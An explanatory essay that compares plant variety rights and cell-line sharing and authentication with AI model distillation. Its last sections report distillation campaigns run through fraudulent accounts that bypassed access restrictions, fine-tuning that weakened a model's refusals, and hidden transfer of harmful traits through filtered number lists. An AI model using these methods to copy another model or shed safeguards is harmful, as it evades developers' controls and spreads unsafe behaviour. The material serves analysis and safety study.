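The guidance interprets "predominantly" as meaning that the new variety keeps almost the whole genome of the first. Any variety with a single parent qualifies automatically, whether it arose through mutation, genetic modification or genome editing. An ordinary cross between two parents takes on average half its genes from each. A breeder can raise one parent's share by backcrossing, or repeatedly crossing the offspring with that parent. After *n* backcrosses the average share is 1 − (½)^(*n*+1), which is 75% after one, 87.5% after two and about 98% after five.

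Breeders can estimate how close two varieties are by comparing their DNA at many points in the genome, but varieties of the same crop match at many of those points anyway. If two parents match at a proportion *s* of the points, a line that takes a share *g* of its genome from the first parent should match that parent at a proportion *g* + (1 − *g*)*s*. The same breeding method therefore produces a higher match in a crop whose varieties are closely related than in a diverse one.

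| Breeding method | Match if the parents share 60% | Match if the parents share 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross | 80% | 95% |
| One backcross | 90% | 97.5% |
| Two backcrosses | 95% | 98.8% |

A 95% match would suggest two backcrosses in the first crop and nothing unusual in the second. UPOV therefore suggests that thresholds might be set crop by crop, but sets none itself. It also warns that similarity alone does not prove descent. Two varieties can be very alike without either being derived from the other if they come from the same cross, or if their breeders worked separately towards the same goal with related plants.

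The first breeder has to raise the claim, because the treaty gives the offices that grant variety rights no role in it. Those offices may register the derived variety, in which case anyone selling it needs permission from both breeders. The claimant can begin with evidence of genetic descent or of matching characteristics. According to the guidance, that evidence might in some situations shift the burden of proof to the second breeder, who would then have to produce breeding records showing that the variety came from somewhere else. This is sensible, since the second breeder knows how the variety was made, but the guidance is not binding and courts may assign the burden differently.

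Few cases about essentially derived varieties have reached judgment. *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)*, by AIPH, the international association of ornamental growers, describes the decisions as so inconsistent that suing seemed too risky. One uncertainty was how many differences from the original a derived variety could have. The 2023 guidance sets no maximum and allows differences in essential characteristics. The Dutch plant variety board, Raad voor plantenrassen, concludes in *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* that this widens the first breeder's protection.

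The wider rule makes it harder to profit from a small edit to someone else's variety. It could also discourage breeders from making large improvements to a single protected parent, because they would still need permission from the parent's owner to sell the result. The third condition does little to help them, since it disregards differences produced by the derivation.

The treaty limits how far these claims can accumulate. Suppose one breeder derives variety B from A, and another derives C from B. Anyone selling C needs permission from A's breeder and, if C has its own protection, from C's breeder, but not from B's. The same rule applies however long the chain is. The first breeder's claim ends when A's protection expires, and it doesn't apply in countries where A was never protected.

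### Paying for breeding without restricting access

The best evidence that such a system can pay for new varieties comes from Australia. Its main wheat, barley and canola breeding programmes depend on end-point royalties to survive, according to slides from the country's intellectual property office, even though a quarter or more of the wheat and barley royalties may go unpaid. In Europe, Euroseeds points to slower yield gains in cereals than in hybrid crops such as maize. Weak royalty collection may have contributed by leaving breeders with less to spend, but the crops also differ biologically, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to collection.

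Variety rights do little to restrict who can obtain a variety. A rival breeder can buy a bag of seed and cross it with other plants, and a small European farmer can replant the harvest every year without paying. Australian growers have been able to share seed of some varieties with one another. A study described in Seed World's *Worldwide Seed Royalty Collection* (2012) found that this sharing harmed the certified seed trade but suited breeders, who gained market share. The Winterboers' sales cost Asgrow money because it earned its income from seed, but a breeder paid for each tonne harvested can profit when growers pass a variety on, provided they declare what they harvest.

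## Cell lines

Australian breeders can collect a royalty on grain because nearly all of it passes through a buyer. But biologists have often given living cells directly to one another, without a sale or written record.

Ordinary human cells divide about 50 times in a dish and then stop, partly because the ends of their chromosomes shorten with each division. An immortal cell line is a population of cells that has escaped this limit and keeps dividing as long as someone feeds it. Many such lines come from tumours, whose cells often make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the chromosome ends.

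A frozen vial typically holds about a million cells. If they double once a day, a laboratory that thaws one vial has 128 million cells after a week, enough to fill more than 100 new ones. It can freeze these in liquid nitrogen and thaw one whenever it needs another batch. If each of 100 vials is used to grow 100 more, the laboratory gets 10,000 vials, none of them more than two weeks' growth from the original. Researchers limit this growth because cells gradually change as they divide, and the last vial should behave like the first.

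### HeLa

The first immortal human cell line came from Henrietta Lacks, a 31-year-old Black woman with cervical cancer. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from her tumour in February 1951 without her knowledge, and she died later that year. George Gey, who ran a laboratory at the hospital, found that the cells kept dividing. He named them HeLa and gave them to colleagues who asked. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* reports that researchers often carried cells between laboratories in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, that cell lines had no standard names, and that new arrivals were not quarantined.

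Free sharing spread the cells quickly and greatly helped medicine, including work on the polio vaccine. According to CBS News, Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from the cells, but many companies have patented ways of using them.

By the 1980s, some biologists worried that patients or institutions could claim ownership of cells already in circulation. In a letter to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1986) warned against letting ownership of a cell extend to its progeny, because scientists would then need a trail of ownership certificates before experimenting on a derived line. He suggested treating every line as public property unless someone had registered it when doctors took the tissue or a laboratory first cultured it.

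In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), John Moore's doctor had used cells from Moore's spleen to develop a patented cell line without telling him. The California Supreme Court held that Moore could not sue for the taking of his property, but could sue over the doctor's failure to disclose his research and financial interests when seeking consent. The court was similarly concerned that a property claim would extend to every laboratory that received the cells, including those that knew nothing about their origin.

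Lacks's descendants later gained some control over information about the cells. In March 2013 researchers in Germany published the HeLa genome without consulting the family, who share some of Lacks's DNA, and withdrew the data after objections. That August the family reached an agreement with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The full sequence is kept in a restricted database. Scientists must apply to see it, and a group that includes family members reviews the applications. NIH expects the researchers it funds to put any new HeLa sequences in the database, but can only ask others to do so. The agreement does not restrict the cells, so anyone with a HeLa culture and a sequencing machine can produce the data again.

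Lacks's estate has also sued companies for unjust enrichment, alleging that they kept a benefit they ought in fairness to pay for. Such a claim does not require a contract, so the estate can sue companies that never dealt with Lacks. Law360's *Henrietta Lacks' Family Still Seeks Justice For 'Immortal' Cells* (2024) reports three suits against four companies. Thermo Fisher Scientific settled in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March, according to Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026). The suit against Ultragenyx was still active then. The settlements are confidential and leave open whether a business that uses HeLa today owes the family anything.

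### A standard contract for sharing cells

Institutions that supply cells often require a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets what a recipient may do with biological material and its descendants. Some suppliers have used these contracts to claim whatever the recipient discovers. *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreements* (2004), a law student's survey of such contracts, describes a case in which DuPont gave a professor at Washington State University access to its collection of mutant plants in return for ownership of all inventions from the collaboration. A researcher in the professor's laboratory used the collection to discover a gene, and a federal court held that DuPont owned the rights to it.

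Negotiating a separate contract for each transfer also delayed research. NIH's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (UBMTA, 1995) offers universities and other nonprofit institutions standard terms that they sign once. Each later transfer needs only a short letter identifying the material and the people involved. The agreement divides what a recipient might make into four groups.

- Progeny are unchanged descendants, such as new cells grown from the original ones.
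- Unmodified derivatives are unchanged parts or products of the original, such as a protein the cells make or a subclone, a culture grown from cells selected out of the line.
- Modifications are new substances that contain the original material, its progeny or its unmodified derivatives.
- Everything else made using the material, but not containing it, belongs to the recipient.

Suppose University A sends a vial of lung tumour cells to a scientist at University B, who grows more of them and then inserts a jellyfish gene that makes them glow green.

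| What B makes | Category | Owner | Can B pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tumour cells | Progeny | A | No, B must refer requests to A |
| A subclone of the tumour cells | Unmodified derivative | A | No, B must refer requests to A |
| Green tumour cells | Modification | B, but A still owns the tumour cells in them | To nonprofits for research and teaching, on terms that protect A; for commercial purposes only with A's written consent |
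| An antibody from a mouse injected with the cells | Other substance | B | Yes |

B's scientist may not give the original cells to anyone else, even a colleague at B, without A's written consent. In return, A agrees to supply the original cells to other nonprofit scientists who want to repeat B's research, if it has enough. B may not use the original or the green cells to screen a collection of possible drugs, because the agreement counts that as a commercial purpose.

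If B sends the green cells to University C under the same agreement and C adds another gene, A still owns the tumour cells in C's line and B still owns its green version. C would need consent from both before supplying the new line to a company. The 1991 plant variety treaty avoids this build-up of claims, because breeders in the middle of a chain have no claim on later varieties.

The UBMTA also ends if the material becomes generally available from other sources, such as a catalogue or public repository. The recipient then has to follow only the least restrictive terms those sources offer. This makes sense for a contract meant to encourage sharing, but it would be useless for containing something dangerous, because the restrictions would loosen as the material became easier to get.

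### People who never signed

If someone at B gives the green cells to a company without permission, A can sue B for breaking the agreement, but the company made no promise to A. NIH warned in 1995 that an organisation outside the agreement might not be bound by its terms. Terms of service for AI models have the same weakness.

A might still sue the company for infringing a patent, if A has one, or for keeping A's cells. Ownership helped Yeshiva University in a dispute with Greenberg, a former employee who had left with an antibody that detects markers of Alzheimer's disease. A New York court ruled in 1998 that the university owned the antibody, but by then she had been giving it to other people without getting the university's approval or using its transfer agreement.

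Other disputes have ended in payments or settlements. Peter Seeburg, a scientist who had left the University of California for the biotechnology company Genentech, testified that he and a colleague removed vials from their old laboratories late one New Year's Eve. The vials contained part of a growth hormone gene. Genentech agreed to pay the university $2 million for the material 18 months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stakes Are Huge in Genentech Patent Trial Over Growth Drug*. A 1983 dispute at the university's San Diego campus, over a cell line that a researcher had taken to Japan, ended in a settlement, according to an archive entry at the Science History Institute.

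Many transfers happen without a contract. By October 2003 the UBMTA had 229 signatories, but an NIH working group had found that few universities seemed to use it even for routine exchanges. The law professors Arti Rai and Rebecca Eisenberg blamed the incentives of university licensing offices, whose staff saw bringing in revenue as their main job and were tempted to use stricter contracts whenever a material might be valuable. AUTM, an association of university technology managers, still offers the agreement to new signatories on its *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* page. It keeps the list of members but warns institutions that they rely on the list at their own risk.

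### Cells under the wrong name

Informal sharing also left many scientists working with the wrong cells. A mislabelled vial or a shared bottle of nutrient fluid can introduce one line into another. Suppose a single HeLa cell falls into a flask containing a million cells of a slower-growing line. If HeLa cells double every day and the others every two days, HeLa will make up half the flask after about 40 days and more than 99% two weeks later. Anyone who then shares the culture under its old name is passing on mislabelled HeLa cells.

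Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 that HeLa cells had taken over 18 supposedly different lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later found HeLa in more than 40 cultures by looking for a particular form of an enzyme and the absence of a Y chromosome. Many colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment.

The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a group of volunteer scientists, now maintains a public list of such errors. Its *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026) lists 608 cell lines. For 560 of them, nobody knows of any surviving authentic cells. HeLa is the most common contaminant, with 145 entries. Seventy-three lines came from a different species from the one on their labels. The register cannot show what share of all cell lines is wrong, because it includes only errors that someone has found and reported.

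*The ghosts of HeLa* (Horbach and Halffman, 2017) estimated how far these errors had spread through published research. It started with the 451 lines then on the register that had no known authentic stock. Horbach and Halffman found the papers that had introduced 255 of these lines and collected later articles citing those papers. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451 lines, changing or dropping names with other common meanings, such as "WISH".

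The two searches found 32,755 articles, which other papers had cited more than 500,000 times. In random samples, 6.5% of the articles did not belong in the count, and the researchers put the maximum error at 10%. Removing a tenth would still leave about 29,500. The searches probably missed more papers than they wrongly included, because authors often mention their cell lines only in the body of an article.

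A paper based on misidentified cells can still be right, since some experiments would work with almost any human cell. In other cases the mistake invalidates a comparison between cell lines. One team used the prostate cancer line ALVA-31 and then repeated its work on PC-3 to check that the result was not limited to one type of cell, but the two lines were the same. Researchers had reported this in 2001, yet at most two of 20 later papers that used ALVA-31 mentioned it.

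*Cell line authentication* (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that researchers spent about $990 million on 9,894 papers using just two cell lines that were really HeLa, or roughly $100,000 a paper. The estimate overstates the waste because it counts the full cost of research whose results may still be partly useful.

### DNA profiling

The standard test examines short tandem repeats, places in the genome where a short DNA sequence repeats several times in a row. The number of repeats varies between people. Someone might have 11 copies of a sequence on the chromosome from one parent and 14 on the chromosome from the other, which a laboratory records as 11,14. If two unrelated people had a one-in-ten chance of having the same pair at each of eight independent places, the chance of matching at all eight would be one in 100 million.

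Tumour cells can gain or lose repeats as they divide, so laboratories allow some differences. One common score is

match = 2 × shared values / total values in both profiles

If two profiles have 16 values each and share 15, the score is 30/32, or 94%. Laboratories generally treat 80% or more as evidence that the cells came from the same person. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* describes a particularly bad result for six widely used lines that had supposedly come from adenoid cystic carcinoma, a cancer that often starts in the salivary glands. Three were HeLa, one was bladder cancer, and a separate DNA test found that the other two came from a mouse and a rat.

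The green cells from University B would still match the profile of University A's original line, because adding one gene does not normally change the repeats. Developers of model fingerprints want a similar test of AI ancestry that still works after a model has been changed. However, the cell profile identifies the person the cells came from, not the laboratory that supplied them or its terms, so it cannot distinguish A's authorised cells from unauthorised ones. Cells from inbred mice are also hard to tell apart, a problem familiar to plant breeders, because unrelated lines from the same strain can have very similar DNA.

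A test also needs a reference profile to compare the result with. Cellosaurus (2026), the main public catalogue of cell lines, has profiles for 10,073 of its 168,970 entries, about 6%.

### What the journal checks found

In 2010, the *International Journal of Cancer* began asking authors to authenticate all human cell lines. It had earlier tried to persuade leading journals and funding agencies to jointly adopt the same rule, but they replied that authors and reviewers were responsible for checking cells. Several publishers have since introduced weaker requirements. NIH, Cancer Research UK and Germany's Wilhelm Sander Foundation also ask grant applicants for evidence of authentication.

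Souren and colleagues reviewed 747 manuscripts that a journal considered between July 2018 and June 2021. About 65% lacked valid documents for their cells when submitted. Of the 4,138 cell lines used in the manuscripts, 216, or 5.2%, were misidentified. The true figure may be higher, because authors never supplied valid documents for about a quarter of the lines. About 40% of the errors were not in public databases, so the journal could not have caught them just by checking names against a list.

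The journal rejected 35 manuscripts for serious problems with their cells, including six with clearly falsified documents. But rejection often did little to correct the research. The editors followed up 63 manuscripts they had rejected or returned and found that other journals had published 50 of them. Of these, 45 still included data from misidentified cells, even though the authors knew about the problem. In five cases, someone had simply renamed the cells.

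A strict journal can therefore reject data from misidentified cell lines, but authors can still publish the same data elsewhere. Misidentified lines also remain common in some areas of research. *Misspellings or “miscellings”* checked 36 recent papers about one small RNA molecule and found misidentified lines in 17% of them. The sample is too small and specialised to represent biology as a whole, but it suggests that testing has not become routine everywhere.

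### Stem cells and a cut-off date

The United States tried a different kind of control for human embryonic stem cells, which can grow indefinitely and develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers obtained these cells by destroying embryos a few days old. A 1996 law barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos, but did not rule out funding later work on the resulting cells.

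On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support embryonic stem cell research only on lines whose derivation had begun by that date. The embryos also had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have consented without payment. Bush wanted research on existing cells to continue without encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos.

Under the rule, a cell's eligibility depended on its ancestry. Descendants of an eligible line stayed eligible however many times they divided. Cells derived from another embryo a day after the cutoff did not qualify, even if they were just as useful and the embryo had been donated under identical conditions.

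Bush said more than 60 lines existed. NIH eventually listed 78 eligible derivations, but only 21 became available to researchers. Some of the listed cells never developed into stable lines, and others stayed with owners who could not or would not supply them. Many of the available lines had grown alongside mouse cells, which made them less attractive for treating patients.

A short list also strengthened the suppliers' position. The University of Wisconsin's patent foundation held a patent on the cells and set up the WiCell Research Institute to distribute five lines. Scientists had to pay $5,000 a line and accept contractual restrictions, according to *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreements*.

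The federal rule did not stop laboratories from deriving new lines with other money. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard announced 17 lines in 2004 and offered them to other researchers. California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research that November, and states including Connecticut and New York started smaller programmes. Universities had to keep this work separate from their federal grants, so some bought duplicate equipment or set up separate laboratories.

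Congress voted twice to relax the rule, and Bush vetoed both bills. President Barack Obama revoked the rule in March 2009. NIH then replaced the cut-off date with conditions on how clinics had obtained the embryos and the donors' consent, and approved the first 13 lines that December. *Current status* (2026), a monthly count by the international stem cell registry hPSCreg, listed 1,125 human embryonic lines in April 2026.

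The rule controlled federal spending for more than seven years. NIH paid the grants and could check the cells in a proposal against a short public list, and universities that broke the rule risked losing a lot of other federal funding. But the rule did not stop laboratories from destroying more embryos to make new lines, because states and private donors were willing to pay for the research.

### Repositories, regulators and informal sharing

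Some of the best evidence on sharing comes from Germany's national cell bank, the DSMZ, which tested 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines sent by 290 laboratories in 23 countries between 1990 and 2014. The contamination rate fell from 15% to 6% over the period for lines that the sender had obtained from a certified bank or from the scientists who first established them, but stayed between 14% and 18% for lines from other sources, such as neighbouring laboratories. Laboratories that use certified banks may also be more careful in other ways, but repeated testing at the source probably explains much of the difference.

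Thousands of laboratories can rely on one repository's checks, provided those checks are good. The DSMZ now supplies more than 750 human and animal cancer lines worldwide, according to the Leibniz Institute DSMZ's *Cell lines for national and international cancer research* (2026). But several Chinese cell banks and companies have sold lines contaminated with HeLa, sometimes with misleading certificates. The *International Journal of Cancer* accepted invoices from such suppliers as proof of a cell line's identity, and now has to correct some of the papers it published.

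Drug regulators have more power than journals because a company that fails their tests cannot take the same product to another regulator in the same country. Within a few years of the first reports of cell cultures contaminated with mycoplasma, bacteria that can infect a culture without making it cloudy, US authorities began requiring vaccine makers to test for it. Contamination then fell considerably. Companies that grow vaccines or antibody drugs in cells must also document where the cells came from and test their identity. They have good reason to keep those records from the start, since a gap could delay a valuable product.

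None of these checks applies when one scientist gives another a vial for an experiment that nobody submits to a strict journal or a drug regulator. US law does regulate such transfers for a short list of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, including the Ebola viruses. Under rules that took effect in 2003, the sender and recipient both generally had to be registered, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to approve each transfer in advance. The recipient had to confirm delivery within two days and report any package more than 48 hours late. Transferring a listed agent to an unregistered person could bring up to five years in prison, whether or not the sender had signed a contract.

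These rules are much closer than the UBMTA to what controlling a dangerous AI capability would require, but they still depend on each laboratory keeping accurate records. In January 2003 a professor at Texas Tech University reported vials of plague bacteria missing. He had accidentally destroyed them without properly documenting it.

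## Training AI models on the outputs of other models

A scientist who receives a HeLa culture can grow more cells without going back to the supplier, but a customer of a closed AI model receives only text and has to train a second model on it to approximate the first. How close the second model gets depends on how much information the first model's outputs contain, how many of them the customer collects, and what the second model could already do.

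### Probabilities, answers and grades

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, set out the standard method of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities instead of only its first choice. If option *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

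p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum covers all the options. *T*, the temperature, is 1 in ordinary use, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a score of 6, Sydney 3 and Paris 0. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The student can then learn that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Paris, which the correct answer alone would not have shown.

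Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss

L = (1 − α) × [−log q(y)] + α × T² × Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The first term penalises the student for giving the correct answer, *y*, a low probability. The sum in the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's *p* when both use the higher temperature. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Raising the temperature weakens the second term's effect on the parameters by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to restore it.

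Hinton and his colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on 10,000 test images, and a larger one made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's outputs, it made only 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they corrected a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had shown which of those images looked a bit like a 3.

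Outsiders rarely get a full set of probabilities from a commercial model. They can train on its written answers instead, using the loss

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where *x* is the prompt and *y_t* the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer. Averaged over many answers, this loss equals the teacher's own unpredictability, which the student cannot change, plus the same divergence as before at a temperature of 1. Enough written answers will therefore push a student towards the teacher's probabilities. It takes more of them, since each step reveals one chosen token and not the odds of every alternative. A company that withholds the probabilities slows distillation but does not prevent it.

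A model learns more from another model's answers when they include the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning written before the conclusion. The answer "204" to a mathematics problem is little help in solving the next one, but a worked solution may contain thousands of tokens showing the method.

The teacher can also grade answers. The student writes several, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This trains the student on its own mistakes, and its developer may need only a short reply from the teacher for each answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* also describes asking a teacher to criticise samples of reasoning, and training a student until a separate model can no longer distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's.

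| Method | What the student's developer needs | Can an outsider get it through a paid interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probability for every token | Rarely in full, though some services return the few likeliest tokens |
| Matching internal activity | The teacher's parameters | No |
| Training on final answers | Written answers | Yes |
| Training on reasoning | The full chain of thought | Usually not from leading closed models, which show a summary or nothing |
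| Grading | Scores or comments | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so an outsider may be technically able to train a model on that output but not have permission to.

### From copying style to teaching skills

Early attempts looked more successful than they were. In March 2023 a Stanford group collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train Alpaca, a version of a small Meta model. When the students who built Alpaca compared answers without knowing which model had written them, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

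Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such models more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained students with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT. Paid raters judged about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, more imitation data helped little or not at all, while starting from a larger model helped a good deal. The students had learned to sound confident and well organised. They did improve on a narrow task when the researchers collected examples aimed at it.

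Later that year, Microsoft researchers improved on this approach by training a model called Orca on millions of step-by-step explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Orca scored more than twice as high as an earlier imitation model on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the best-known comparison between distillation and learning without a teacher. DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which involved reasoning, and discarded reasoning that led to wrong answers. It then trained several existing open-weight models on these examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by that model, by a distilled model of the same size, and by R1.

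| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap between R1 and the model trained without a teacher on the AIME problems, and 43% on the science questions, which depend more on stored knowledge. DeepSeek tried only one size of model in this comparison. It also owned the teacher, so it could use complete reasoning that a customer of a closed model would not normally see.

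Very few examples can help a student model that is already capable. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after it. A thousand solutions cannot contain much mathematics that was new to the student, so the training probably taught it mainly to reason at greater length with what it already knew. That would also explain some of the difference from 2023, when the available students knew far less.

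Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with distillation, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time and brought the model's AIME 2024 score to 67.6%, while distillation took 1,800 hours and brought it to 74.4%. But in this form of distillation, the student model wrote the answers and the teacher model supplied its probabilities at each step, which an outsider usually cannot obtain. A tenfold saving inside a company is therefore a poor guide to what a rival can save through a paid interface. Epoch AI estimated that the saving for developers approaching the frontier was several-fold, probably less than tenfold.

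To measure the value of hidden reasoning, OpenAI trained some student models on exact reasoning and others on summaries of it, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The students trained on the exact text generally did better on cybersecurity tests. They kept an advantage after additional reinforcement learning when the testers let them use more computing power for each problem. This supports OpenAI's decision to hide the full text, but the study compared exact reasoning with summaries, so it does not show how much a student gains from summaries alone. Training after distillation also matters, because Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that seem to work immediately after distillation fail once the student is trained further.

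### Whether safeguards are copied too

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add external safeguards such as filters and account checks. A student model, which is trained on another model's outputs, cannot acquire the external safeguards from them. Whether it learns to refuse dangerous requests depends on which outputs it is trained on.

Gudibande and colleagues found that their students produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because the examples included ChatGPT's cautious replies. But training on a teacher's harmless answers can also weaken safeguards a student already has. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took a Meta chat model with safety training and trained it further on the Alpaca examples, which contain almost nothing harmful, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

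Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, formalize the worry that distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher in useful ability while leaving it far from the teacher in stability and control. They define a measure of each difference and propose designing models so that the two shrink together, but have not built or tested such a model.

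The campaigns that developers report make the worry more plausible, because they mostly involve coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and a dataset of only successful answers on those subjects contains few refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concludes that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections. That is reasonable, though the report gives no safety tests of the students. A student's developer can also add its own restrictions. Anthropic saw requests for inoffensive replies to questions about Chinese dissidents and party leaders, probably meant for training a model to steer away from those subjects.

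### Traits that do not appear in the text

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that student models can also pick up traits that their training examples never mention. They told an OpenAI model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list, then trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

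The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher model that gave harmful advice because it had been trained on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or disturbing answers to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

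The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and further training changes the teacher's by a small amount *d*. For a given input, this shifts the teacher's output by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to match that output, its parameters change by

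s = η JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different parameters, they have different *J*s and the proof no longer applies.

A company's own base model would probably not acquire hidden traits in this way from training on Claude's answers, but it could still copy any habit visible in the text. The risk is greater among models derived from the same open-weight model, where a developer may train one on another's output and believe filtering has made the data safe.

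### Copies of copies

Training each generation of AI models on text written by the previous one can reduce quality, as replanting seed from hybrid maize does, though for a different reason. Each generation learns from only a limited sample of that text, so it tends to miss rare words, facts and styles, and it adds errors of its own.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that language models get worse when each is trained on text generated by the previous one. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Perplexity, a standard measure of a model's error in predicting real text, rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church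 towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round, the decline was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out the difference for a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first. If developers add new data to the old, the error is

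1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first, and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times. Real language models are more complicated, but in the researchers' experiments they also stopped getting worse when the original data stayed in the mix.

Declining quality therefore does little to prevent the copying of AI models. A farmer cannot stop genes from segregating, but an AI developer can keep human writing in the training data, discard wrong answers and go back to the original teacher model. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

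### Accounts and exchanges

A developer that suspects unauthorised distillation can examine prompts, answers, payments and network addresses, but it normally cannot see what happens to the answers afterwards. Most public accusations therefore combine evidence about who collected the answers with an inference about how those collectors used them.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek,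 Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It later accused the technology group Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
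| Alibaba | 28.8 million in six weeks | 25,000 |

Anthropic based the February attributions on network addresses, information attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. This is fairly specific evidence about who sent the requests, but Anthropic has not published the records for others to check.

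The evidence about training is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was working on, and found that the campaign's timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to that version within 24 hours. Distillation is the more likely explanation because the prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, although a company that only wanted Claude to help its programmers might also have switched versions.

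The DeepSeek figure is harder to interpret. The 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, and tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's initial training. But the exchanges included grading, and 1,000 well-chosen examples made a measurable difference to the Qwen model in the s1 experiment. Anthropic's count alone is not enough to determine whether its answers contributed a lot to DeepSeek's models or almost nothing.

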